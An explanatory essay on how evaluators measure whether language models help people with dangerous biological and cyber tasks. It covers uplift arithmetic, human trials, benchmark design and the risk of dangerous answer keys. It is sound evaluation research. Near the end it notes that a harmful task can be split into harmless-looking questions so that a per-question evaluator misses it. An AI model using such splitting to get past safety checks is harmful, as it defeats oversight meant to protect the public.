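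If the project has a fourth step that only 2 percent of people get through, with or without the model, the uplift on the whole project is still 2.7, but the chance of finishing rises only from 0.25 to 0.69 percent. Out of 1,000 people who tried, about four more would finish.

A model that didn't help with the first three steps but raised the chance of success on the fourth from 2 to 6 percent would help slightly more, with an uplift of 3. Testers therefore need to know which step is hardest and whether a model can help with it. In biology, that step may be one that information can't solve, such as obtaining restricted materials.

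### Retries, checks and repeated mistakes

Most people who fail at something can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Three attempts raise a 50 percent chance of success to 87.5 percent and a 70 percent chance to 97.3 percent. Retries help everyone, so they can shrink the uplift ratio while making the project much more likely to succeed. The table applies this to the three-step project, leaving out the very hard fourth step.

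| Conditions | Finish without a model | Finish with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 |
| Up to three attempts at each step | 67.0% | 92.1% | 1.4 |
| Up to three attempts at the whole project | 33.0% | 71.6% | 2.2 |
| One attempt, but the same people succeed at every step | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

The second row assumes that people notice a failure as soon as it happens. The third row assumes that they find out only at the end and have to start again, so they waste many attempts. A model that is good at spotting errors could therefore be very useful even if its first answer is rarely right.

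The last row drops the assumption that steps are independent. A careful person is likely to be careful throughout, and a wrong belief can spoil several steps at once. In the extreme case, the same people pass every step, so half of all people finish without a model instead of one in eight. When success at different steps is correlated like this, more people finish, but the gains from the model no longer multiply across steps.

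Retries also help less when each attempt repeats the same mistake. A gardener who believes that hard tap water is good for blueberries may water three sets of bushes with it and lose them all.

Multiplying the success rates for each step can also overestimate success on the whole task if testers supply fresh materials for each step, as in ABC-Bench. The result is accurate only if each rate is measured among people who have completed the earlier steps and are working with what those steps produced.

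### OpenAI's early study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had used GPT-4.

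GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups' gains aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of the model that answered risky questions without refusing.

The scoring partly accounted for how steps depend on each other, since participants who missed a basic step got no points for more advanced steps in that part of the task. But each of the five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent, because OpenAI wanted to avoid teaching participants too much. The scores therefore don't show whether the small gains would have added up over a single project.

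OpenAI also looked for signs that GPT-4 helped people combine information in new ways and found none. Scores for innovation were low in every group, possibly because well-known techniques were enough for the tasks. GPT-4 had no search or other tools in this study and is far weaker than current models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers, mostly from the American company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, using models for every second task. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and they typically did one long coding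 task each, with or without models. The study used leading models from 2025 and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest task.

People with models were about 3.4 times as accurate as people without them, with accuracy rising from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper's figure of 4.16 times, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

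Models working alone often did even better than people using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 0.605 by itself, while people with access to models averaged 0.422. On a molecular biology test, the figures were 0.492 and 0.253. People were therefore not getting all the help the models could give. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense if the models usually knew more than their users.

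The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where people with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. But a few participants found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early, so this is weak evidence that people and models combine well.

The models may have helped partly by catching mistakes. Answers written with a model were 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error, although the interval ran from 6 to 67 points and language models classified the answers. People still judged their own answers poorly. Participants with models who said they were 100 percent confident scored only about 0.45 on average. Someone this overconfident will often move on to the next step when they should try again.

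### Novices in a laboratory

The other February result comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit that tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models had no safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

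The five tasks were modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used low-risk materials. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and then choose supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, cloning and producing a harmless virus.

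| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. With so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

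The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that models make people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly lowered people's chances of success or raised them considerably. They put the probability that the models helped at all at about 86 percent.

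These results also show that multiplying the success rates for single tasks can underestimate success on the whole task. Active Site states in its summary that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0 percent with models and 1.2 percent without, well below the actual rates. This is partly because people had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce a virus, so the virus figures already include that step. Multiplying only the other two rates gives just under 3 percent with models and just over 2 percent without, or about two people in each group, compared with the four and five who completed all three tasks.

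The rest of the gap suggests that people who succeeded at one hard task were more likely to succeed at the other, although chance may explain some of it. Hong and colleagues had allowed for such a correlation in their planning. Their assumed success rates for the separate tasks multiply to about 13 percent without models and 31 percent with them. When they assumed that success at growing cells was correlated with success at producing a virus, these figures rose to 19 and 40 percent, and the expected uplift fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

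Multiplying the pooled estimate across tasks would also be a mistake. Three tasks with an uplift of 1.42 each would give a combined uplift of about 2.9, but the same analysis put the uplift on the core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 is a prediction for a new task, while the 1.32 reflects the results on these three tasks, including the disappointing result for cloning.

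### Why the two results differ

The gap between an uplift of 3.4 at a computer and 1.4 in a laboratory is less certain than it looks, because the intervals around the two estimates overlap slightly. The computer interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted from odds to success rates, starting from a success rate of 5 percent. The laboratory interval reaches 2.6.

More importantly, the participants had different tasks. In the computer study, experts had already identified the problem and described it in technical language, so a novice could paste the question into a model without fully understanding it. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what was relevant and describe it to the model.

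Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. That could also explain why participants with models became less convinced that the models were useful between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped them.

Poor use of the models may also have hidden some of their ability. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, argues that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. Many participants may have been slow learners, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so more prompting alone probably wouldn't have changed the result, though better prompting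 might have.

The computer study gives better evidence of how much information and analysis a novice can get from a model, while the laboratory trial gives better evidence of whether that is enough for a novice to do the work. Neither study shows what a team of trained biologists could do with the same models.

### Tacit knowledge

The most familiar explanation for a weak laboratory result is tacit knowledge. Someone can read in a model's answer that a dish of cells must be kept free of contamination, but keeping it clean takes careful hand movements that are hard to describe. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy also takes practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they often needed to watch someone do the work.

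Improving written advice won't change much if hands-on skill is the hardest step, like the step in the four-step project that only 2 percent of people get through.

But the results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the people without models managed it. It was also the task where models seemed to help most clearly. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without. The difference was statistically significant, though the researchers didn't adjust for testing several tasks. People with models also finished about six days sooner.

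More than four in five people in each group failed to complete the cloning task, and models didn't improve the completion rate. Yet cloning starts with substantial work at a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect models to help more with cloning than with growing cells.

### Wrong advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation for the cloning result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice.

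Before starting lab work on the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and decide how to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. Only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, so some may have failed because they used those instead.

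Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what people had actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded at cloning | 12 | 41% |

Multiplication works exactly here because each percentage covers only people who passed the previous stage. The four percentages multiply to 16 percent, or 12 out of 77.

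Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. In the original count, the success rate was 21 percent (12 out of 56), which may have made the laboratory work look about twice as hard as it was. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been worse at laboratory work.

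Even perfect advice on cloning would have had a limited effect on the main result, because producing a virus would still have been a bottleneck. Only about 14 people with access to models succeeded at that step, so no more than about 14 could have completed all three core tasks.

The reanalysis also helps explain why unlimited attempts didn't help more participants succeed. They could send their DNA for checking and get the result within a day. Someone with an independent 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But the check didn't tell participants why they had failed, and those who kept using the wrong pieces would keep failing however well they did the lab work. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan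 Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Tacit knowledge may still have mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues chose to examine this step partly because they expected models could help with it, so it may not be typical of the whole trial. Some wrong choices may also have been the participant's fault, for example if someone left out information the model needed.

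But wrong advice is a much less lasting barrier than a lack of tacit knowledge, because developers can improve their models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and cope much better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials could find greater uplift. The improvements in the models are evidence about the quality of the advice, but only a new trial can show what novices would do with it.

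New models often come out before such trials finish. According to the METR article, four leading models came out while this one was running. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices can do with current models, though it still shows how well they do without them. It cost $1.9 million, less than the article's figure for LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and the article describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

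### Counting steps as well as completions

When few people finish a task, counting the steps they complete can reveal progress that the final result doesn't show. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. People with models had a higher completion rate than people without them on every step except the last step of cloning. These 21 results aren't independent, because a group that gets more people through the first step of a task has more people available to pass the second, so a single early advantage can show up in many steps.

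Cybersecurity provides a clearer case, because a model can attempt an entire operation without a person doing any physical work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a practice network, called a cyber range. It reports both how many steps a model completes and whether it completes them all.

A simple calculation shows why both figures are useful. Assume that every step is equally difficult and that a model has to stop at its first failure:

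| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

When the success rate on each step rises from 80 to 90 percent, the average number of steps completed more than doubles. A tester who ran each model ten times would probably see no completed attacks from either, so counting only completed attacks would miss the improvement. When the rate rises from 95 to 98 percent, the average number of steps rises by about half while completed attacks almost triple, so counting only steps would greatly understate the improvement.

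Real steps vary in difficulty. A model might complete 20 easy steps every time and then always stop at the same obstacle. Its average would then be a poor guide to how close it was to finishing.

### Whether any study separates combining from recall

None of the human studies cleanly separates combining information from remembering or finding it. The laboratory trial only partly joined its core tasks. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, but the researchers supplied the virus's DNA, so nobody had to use what they had made in the cloning task. The figures of 5.2 and 6.6 percent therefore come from an easier test than one in which the results of all three tasks have to work together. OpenAI's 2024 study kept its five tasks separate.

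One task in the computer study comes closer. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone who attempted a long virology problem the main published paper on it, whether or not they could use models. People without models averaged 0.582 and people with them averaged 0.534, a difference that could easily be chance. This was the only one of the eight sets of tasks where models didn't raise scores. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed much of the advantage of having a model, because nobody had to search for the paper.

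If they are right, the models' help on other tasks may have come largely from finding information and less from working out how to use it. But only about 15 people attempted the problem. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Nobody did the same task without the paper, so the study can't show how much difference the paper made.

In the cloning reanalysis, participants had the sequences of all the available pieces and of the DNA they were trying to make, so they first had to work out which pieces belonged together. About half of those who requested materials got this wrong or chose the wrong method. These failures look more like failures to combine information than failures to find it, although some of the models may have lacked general knowledge about how such pieces join.

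A test without human participants offers the most direct evidence that a model can know something and still not apply it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; not FutureHouse's LAB-Bench) gave AI agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records. For each decision, the agent saw the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The researchers marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

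The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they had the necessary knowledge. A single-fact test would have credited them with that knowledge but not shown that they often failed to use it.

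The test is small, and it comes from a company that is looking for partners for this work. Each agent attempted each task only once. A hint may also give away part of the decision, so some of the improvement could have come from the hint rather than from knowledge the agent already had.

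## How to build a test that isolates the effect of combining

Reilly and colleagues added a hint to find out whether their agents already had the knowledge a decision required. A tester can check this without giving a hint by asking for each piece of knowledge in a separate question. If a model answers all of these questions correctly but still gets the composed task wrong, it probably failed to combine what it knew.

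### Writing and running paired questions

The tester writes each composed question together with the single-fact items it depends on. For a two-source question, this takes five steps:

1. Find two documents that answer a question together but not separately, such as the fruit manual and the county soil guide.
2. Write the composed question without mentioning the bridge: "What will happen to a blueberry bush planted in open ground in this village?"
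3. Write a single-fact item for each part: "What is the soil like in this village?" and "What happens to blueberries in alkaline soil?"
4. Give a model the composed question with only one of the documents, then with only the other. If it gets the answer either time, rewrite the question or drop it.
5. Put all three questions to the model under test closed-book, then with both documents supplied, then with a search tool.

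Step 4 serves the same purpose as MuSiQue's filter, but it works only if the model hasn't already learned what the missing document says. Most models have learned that blueberries need acid soil, so they could answer from the soil guide alone.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A tester writes 100 two-source questions about gardening, and a model knows both parts of 82 of them. Closed-book, it answers 60 of those 82 correctly, so the single-fact scores overstate its ability on 22 questions. It lacks at least one part of the other 18, but it solves 12 of them with a search tool, so the single-fact scores understate its ability on those 12. The full results might look like this:

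| | Questions | Right closed-book | Right with documents supplied | Right with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows both parts | 82 | 60 | 80 | 76 |
| Model lacks at least one part | 18 | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 96 | 88 |

Someone who saw only the single-fact scores might expect 82 correct answers. The model gets 60 right from memory and 88 with search. The difference of 6 with search understates the prediction errors because they partly cancel out. The model misses 6 questions whose parts it knows and solves 12 whose parts it doesn't, so predictions based on the single-fact scores are wrong for 18 questions.

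In the supplied-documents column, the model misses only 2 of the first 82 questions, compared with 22 closed-book, so its main difficulty is using facts from memory. Across all 100 questions, it misses 4 with the documents and 12 with search, which suggests that about two-thirds of its search failures come from not finding the right pages.

A hundred questions are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. The compositionality gap here is 22 out of 82, or 27 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 18 to 37 percent. With search, the model solved 12 out of 18, and the interval is about 44 to 84 percent. A stronger model would answer both parts of nearly every question correctly, which would leave even fewer questions in the second row. Testers who want to measure how far search makes up for missing knowledge therefore need many questions about obscure facts, such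 as the soil type of a small village.

### A published test with paired questions

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, used a similar method on historical dates. They wrote 390 combined questions from 79 facts, including one where the model must put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing and two other events in order. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered correctly across several wordings of the question. The model also had to answer each sub-question correctly on its own before they counted its answer to the combined question.

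Asking a question in several wordings guards against lucky answers. When the researchers left out this check, the failure rate on combined questions rose by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model, because it included some failures caused by unreliable knowledge.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters knew between 88 and 90 percent of the facts, so a knowledge test would have scored them about the same. But they failed 0, 12 and 47 percent of the two-fact questions. These percentages are rough because only 17 to 25 of the 30 questions passed the checks for each model. Still, the gap between the lowest and highest failure rates, 0 of 17 and 9 of 19, would be very unlikely if those two models were equally good at combining facts.

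Failure rates also depended heavily on the type of question. With four facts, one model failed 38.5 percent of questions of one type and 92.9 percent of another. A tester comparing two subjects, such as gardening and virology, therefore needs to match the types of question as well as the number of facts.

Yu and colleagues also gave one of the models invented facts in the prompt. The model answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and in 32 of those 36 it got the combined question wrong. The newer models that Detkov and colleagues tested with facts in the prompt did far better, although the puzzles were different. Testers should therefore measure how well a model combines information from supplied documents rather than assume that it can.

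### Budgets, grading and contamination

The three conditions are comparable only if the model has the same opportunity to reason in each. When Yu and colleagues switched on one model's extended reasoning, the model corrected 23 of 32 failures. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which examines whether search agents search or only confirm what they already know, turned reasoning off for one model in its closed-book runs and set it to high for another. If a tester allowed reasoning only in the search runs, the apparent benefit of search would include the benefit of reasoning.

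*LiveBrowseComp* gives each model four attempts at a question and reports both the average score and how often at least one attempt succeeded. The average shows what someone can expect from asking once. The second figure shows what they could get from four attempts if they can recognise a correct answer among wrong ones, which a novice often can't.

Too small a budget can also make a model look bad at combining. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5 percent of software flaws of a certain type. With better software for running the model, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Poor elicitation probably lowers scores more on a composed task than on a single-fact item, because a run can go wrong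 in more places. Testers should therefore raise the budget until scores stop improving, or report scores at several budgets.

Prompts also need to be reviewed with each new generation of models. While developing ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that hints about the biology and the method helped earlier models, but later models did better with a simpler prompt.

Long answers are harder to mark fairly. For the blueberry question, a grader might give one mark for saying that the soil is alkaline, one for saying that blueberries need acid soil and one for concluding that the bush will fail. An answer that states both facts but recommends planting would get two marks out of three, even though it fails to combine them. The grader should therefore report the mark for the conclusion separately. In a workflow task, the grader should also record whether the plan contains an error that would ruin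 the result, since a plan with such an error can still have a good average score.

Some apparent failures to combine are marking errors. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures and judged that 70 of them (28 percent) came from scoring or formatting and that the model's reasoning in those cases was largely correct. The answers in their study were short, so the proportion could be higher for essays and plans. At least two experts should mark a sample of long answers without knowing which condition produced them. If the experts' marks differ from each other by about as much as marks differ between conditions, the test can't distinguish the conditions.

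Contamination can turn a composed question into a single-fact item. If a resident has posted online that blueberries always die in this village, a model can repeat the post without combining any facts. Invented facts prevent this, but they rule out a closed-book test, because a model's training data won't cover a village invented for the test. For this reason, Yu and colleagues had to leave three sets of questions about fictional subjects out of their main test. A tester can use real facts for the closed-book run and invented ones for the supplied-documents run. For the search run, the tester can hide the invented documents in a large private collection. The real and invented questions must then be similarly difficult, which the tester can check by supplying the documents for both.

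### ABC-Bench's design principles

Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for tests of agents in biology. Such tests should:

1. measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, while keeping information hazards low;
2. test models as agents, with the tools they would normally have;
3. cover a varied range of abilities;
4. include tasks that match the steps of one path to harm, so that the results together suggest whether a model could complete the path;
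5. score answers objectively and reproducibly;
6. be quick enough to run on many models;
7. include precisely specified human baselines.

The fourth principle comes closest to measuring how well a model combines information, but separate scores for each step don't show whether the agent can use its own earlier work. A tester could find out by running the steps twice, once with correct materials at the start of each step and once with the agent's own output from the previous step.

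Suppose an agent completes each of three steps 90 percent of the time when it gets correct materials. If the steps are independent, it should finish the linked version about 73 percent of the time. If it finishes only 50 percent of the time, linking the steps is causing extra failures, perhaps because its output at one step is acceptable but unsuitable for the next. If it finishes 85 percent of the time, it may be catching and fixing its earlier mistakes. Like paired questions for two sources, this comparison isolates the effect of combining.

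The fifth and sixth principles favour tasks that software can mark. Liu and colleagues prefer fully automatic scoring, then scoring by a validated language model, then by experts with a clear rubric. That order makes sense for cost and consistency, but it may exclude some of the most important composed tasks, because software can run a program but can't easily judge a review of conflicting papers. Liu and colleagues say the main limitation of ABC-Bench's coverage is that an agent can largely complete its tasks by writing code.

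Human baselines would be more informative if experts also answered the single-fact items. A biologist who gets every item right and then fails the composed task may be struggling with the programming, or may not be trying very hard. Experts in the ABC-Bench baseline received $200 per task if they made a reasonable effort, whatever they scored. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, incentives may dramatically affect how people perform. Liu and colleagues suggest that future baselines let experts use their usual tools, and note that the field has no agreed definition of an expert.

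### Comparing whole tasks with their steps

The same design can measure whether a model helps people connect the steps of a project, beyond helping with each step. The tester randomly assigns people to four groups. Two groups do the linked task, one with a model and one without. The other two do the same steps separately, with correct materials supplied for each step, again with and without a model. The tester then divides one uplift by the other:

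$$C = \frac{U_{\text{linked}}}{U_{\text{separate}}}$$

U_linked is the uplift on finishing the linked task. U_separate is the uplift on passing every step separately, and serves as the prediction. The tester calculates it by counting the people who passed every step instead of multiplying the success rates, since the steps are rarely independent. If C is above 1, the model seems to help people connect the steps.

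This comparison needs a very large sample. Suppose 12.5 percent of people pass all three steps separately without a model and 34.3 percent do so with one, an uplift of 2.7. In the linked task, 12.5 percent finish without a model and 51.5 percent with one, an uplift of 4.1, so C is 1.5. By a standard approximation, the tester would need about 800 people in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two uplifts. Detecting the uplift of 2.7 alone would take 60 or 70 people in each of two groups. Measuring C takes more people because it combines the random errors of four groups and because 1.5 is a much smaller effect than 2.7.

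Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At that rate, a trial with 3,200 people would cost about $40 million. Computer tasks would be much cheaper, so testers should probably try this design on those first.

Low success rates make the problem worse. In Active Site's trial, only 6.6 percent of people without models completed the core tasks. At that rate, a tester would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting even a simple doubling. Success rates are also hard to predict. Hong and colleagues report that subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 12 percent of people to succeed without models and 27 percent with them. Both were well above the actual results, though closer than the researchers' own planning figures. Testers should therefore run a pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.

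### The harmful-capability-uplift proposal

Vaccaro and colleagues want these trials to become routine, and they recommend reversing some habits of behavioural science. They argue that missing a dangerous effect in a safety test is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

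The number of people needed for the test depends heavily on how often they succeed without a model. If a model raises success from 10 to 50 percent, about 30 people in each group would be enough. If it raises success from 1 to 5 percent, the uplift is still fivefold, but the tester would need about 470 people in each group. The tasks of greatest concern are probably closer to the second case.

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and only one shares its data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also lists a laboratory pilot with five people in each group.

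When a study finds no significant effect, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether the effect is small enough to ignore, not just report no difference. For example, the upper end of Active Site's pooled interval for uplift on a typical task was 2.62, which is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models on one task. It is weaker evidence against a fivefold uplift on a whole project, since an uplift of 1.8 on each of three independent steps would multiply to almost 6.

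*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold for new causal claims at p < 0.005, which allows far fewer false alarms than the 0.05 that Vaccaro and colleagues use. For a 95 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the stricter threshold requires about 50 percent more people. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards has good reason to accept more false alarms, but a researcher who claims to have shown that models help people combine information should meet the stricter standard, because others will build on that claim.

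Contamination affects trials with people too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the control group may use AI tools at home or hear about the task from someone in the other group. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version of the model for the whole study. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they came out, the first on day 28. This kept the trial more up to date but made it less clear which models the result applies to.

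A trial can also include the model working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the score of people with a model by the higher of two other scores, the model's own and that of people without it:

$$S = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\max(\text{H}, \text{AI})}$$

S is about 0.7 on LAB-Bench in Zhang and colleagues' computer study, because people with models did worse than the best model alone. In a linked task, S might rise above 1 if people catch errors that the model carries from one step to the next.

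*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for watching people closely to learn how uplift happens, and treats statistical power as less important in such descriptive work. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on their long tasks, cataloguing 28 kinds of behaviour, including how people deferred to models. A small study can't estimate C, but it can show someone carrying a wrong result from one step to the next, or a model warning them not to. It would also show which steps are worth linking in a larger trial.

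Even small trials take months, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β measures how uplift changes with that score. With enough trials, fitting this model could settle much of the argument about single-fact tests. If adding scores on composed tasks clearly improved the predictions, single-fact tests would be missing something that affects real uplift. But nine evaluations with different tasks and methods are far too few to fit such a model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to build standard task libraries and versioned testing software, which would make results from different trials easier to pool.

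### When the answer key is dangerous

The answer key for a single-fact item usually repeats what a source already says. The key for a dangerous composed task would contain a conclusion found in no single source, so a tester who wrote one would create the document that the test is meant to guard against. A detailed marking rubric could be worse, since it would list the necessary steps and the mistakes to avoid.

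*Hashmarks* (2023) offers a partial solution for short answers with a protocol that lets people test a model without publishing the correct answers. A hash function turns each answer into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse, and the tester publishes only the string. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether the strings match. But changing a single letter produces a different string, so the method can't mark a plan that can be worded in many ways. The published question also still shows which combination the tester considered important, and people can use the string to check their own guesses. The paper calls the balance between checking knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it "imperfect".

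Testers of longer tasks have three main options:

| Approach | What it avoids | What it loses in validity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in tasks | Any dangerous answer key | Success on the stand-in may not predict success on the dangerous task |
| Restricted access | Publication of the key | Outsiders can't check the questions, the marking or the result |
| Partial chains | A key to the whole process | Errors that involve distant steps go undetected |

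Stand-ins are the safest option and the easiest to share. But a model may answer questions about gardening more accurately than questions about a specialised area of virology, and it may refuse questions about only one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task by features such as the expertise, time and materials it requires. Their example uses 18 features to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones.

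The proposal is unclear about how strong the prediction has to be. Its main text suggests that the stand-in should explain at least 25 percent of the variation in results on the other task, but its appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6 percent. The worked example uses assumed numbers that give its pair of tasks an 88 percent chance of passing. The same numbers would give two tasks with no similarity a 68 percent chance. Vaccaro and colleagues present these details as illustrations that still need testing. Even after that testing, researchers would have compared harmless tasks mainly with one another, so they would still have to extrapolate to a dangerous task.

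Restricted access lets testers study the dangerous subject directly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register of planned studies, with independent experts reviewing the methods before any data collection. This would stop a developer from quietly changing the success criteria after seeing the results. But few people could write or mark the questions, so one expert's mistake could have a large effect. Someone could also steal the answer key.

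With partial chains, testers use the real subject but never put the whole process into one task. For example, they might test each pair of neighbouring steps. In a ten-step process, that covers only 9 of the 45 possible pairs, and it can miss problems that an early choice causes much later. The blueberry couple's choice of pots determines how much rainwater they need to store for the summer, although several other decisions come in between. Testing all 45 pairs would catch more of these problems but would also bring the set closer to a complete answer key. Testers would need to protect the set as a whole as well as the individual questions, and the compilation rule for classified documents addresses the same difficulty.

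Combining these approaches is probably better than using any one of them alone. Testers could publish a large set of harmless stand-ins and restrict access to a small set that has the same structure but covers the dangerous subject. If many models rank in about the same order on both sets, outsiders have some reason to trust the public results. Li and colleagues did a small version of this when they checked WMDP against their withheld questions.

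A harmful task may also be split into questions that each look harmless, so an evaluator who assesses each question alone may miss harm that would be clear from the work as a whole.

### Where testers can extend this method now

Testers can already write paired versions of four kinds of task.

To test literature synthesis, test designers can supply several papers that disagree and ask what the evidence supports. The single-fact items would cover what each paper tested and found. If a model answers those correctly but still relies on the wrong paper, its problem is in weighing the evidence rather than reading the papers.

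Testing tool choice requires only a small change to RAND's test, which didn't match its plain questions to its scenarios. If each scenario had its own plain question and a second question asking which function the goal requires, testers could see which step the model had missed.

A planning task can include one fact that changes several later decisions, such as a village's hard tap water. The tester would first check that the model knows how hard water affects compost, then check whether the plan accounts for it.

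In a troubleshooting task, the cause of a problem can be in a document from an earlier stage. For example, a gardener might report yellow leaves in August, and the explanation might be in the receipt for compost they bought in March. This is harder than the usual troubleshooting question, which includes the relevant details.

Chan and colleagues recommend that future tests measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and report uplift for each type of user. They don't list combining sources as a separate item, so if a model finds every paper but plans badly, the tester would need to add paired questions to tell whether the problem is combining or planning.

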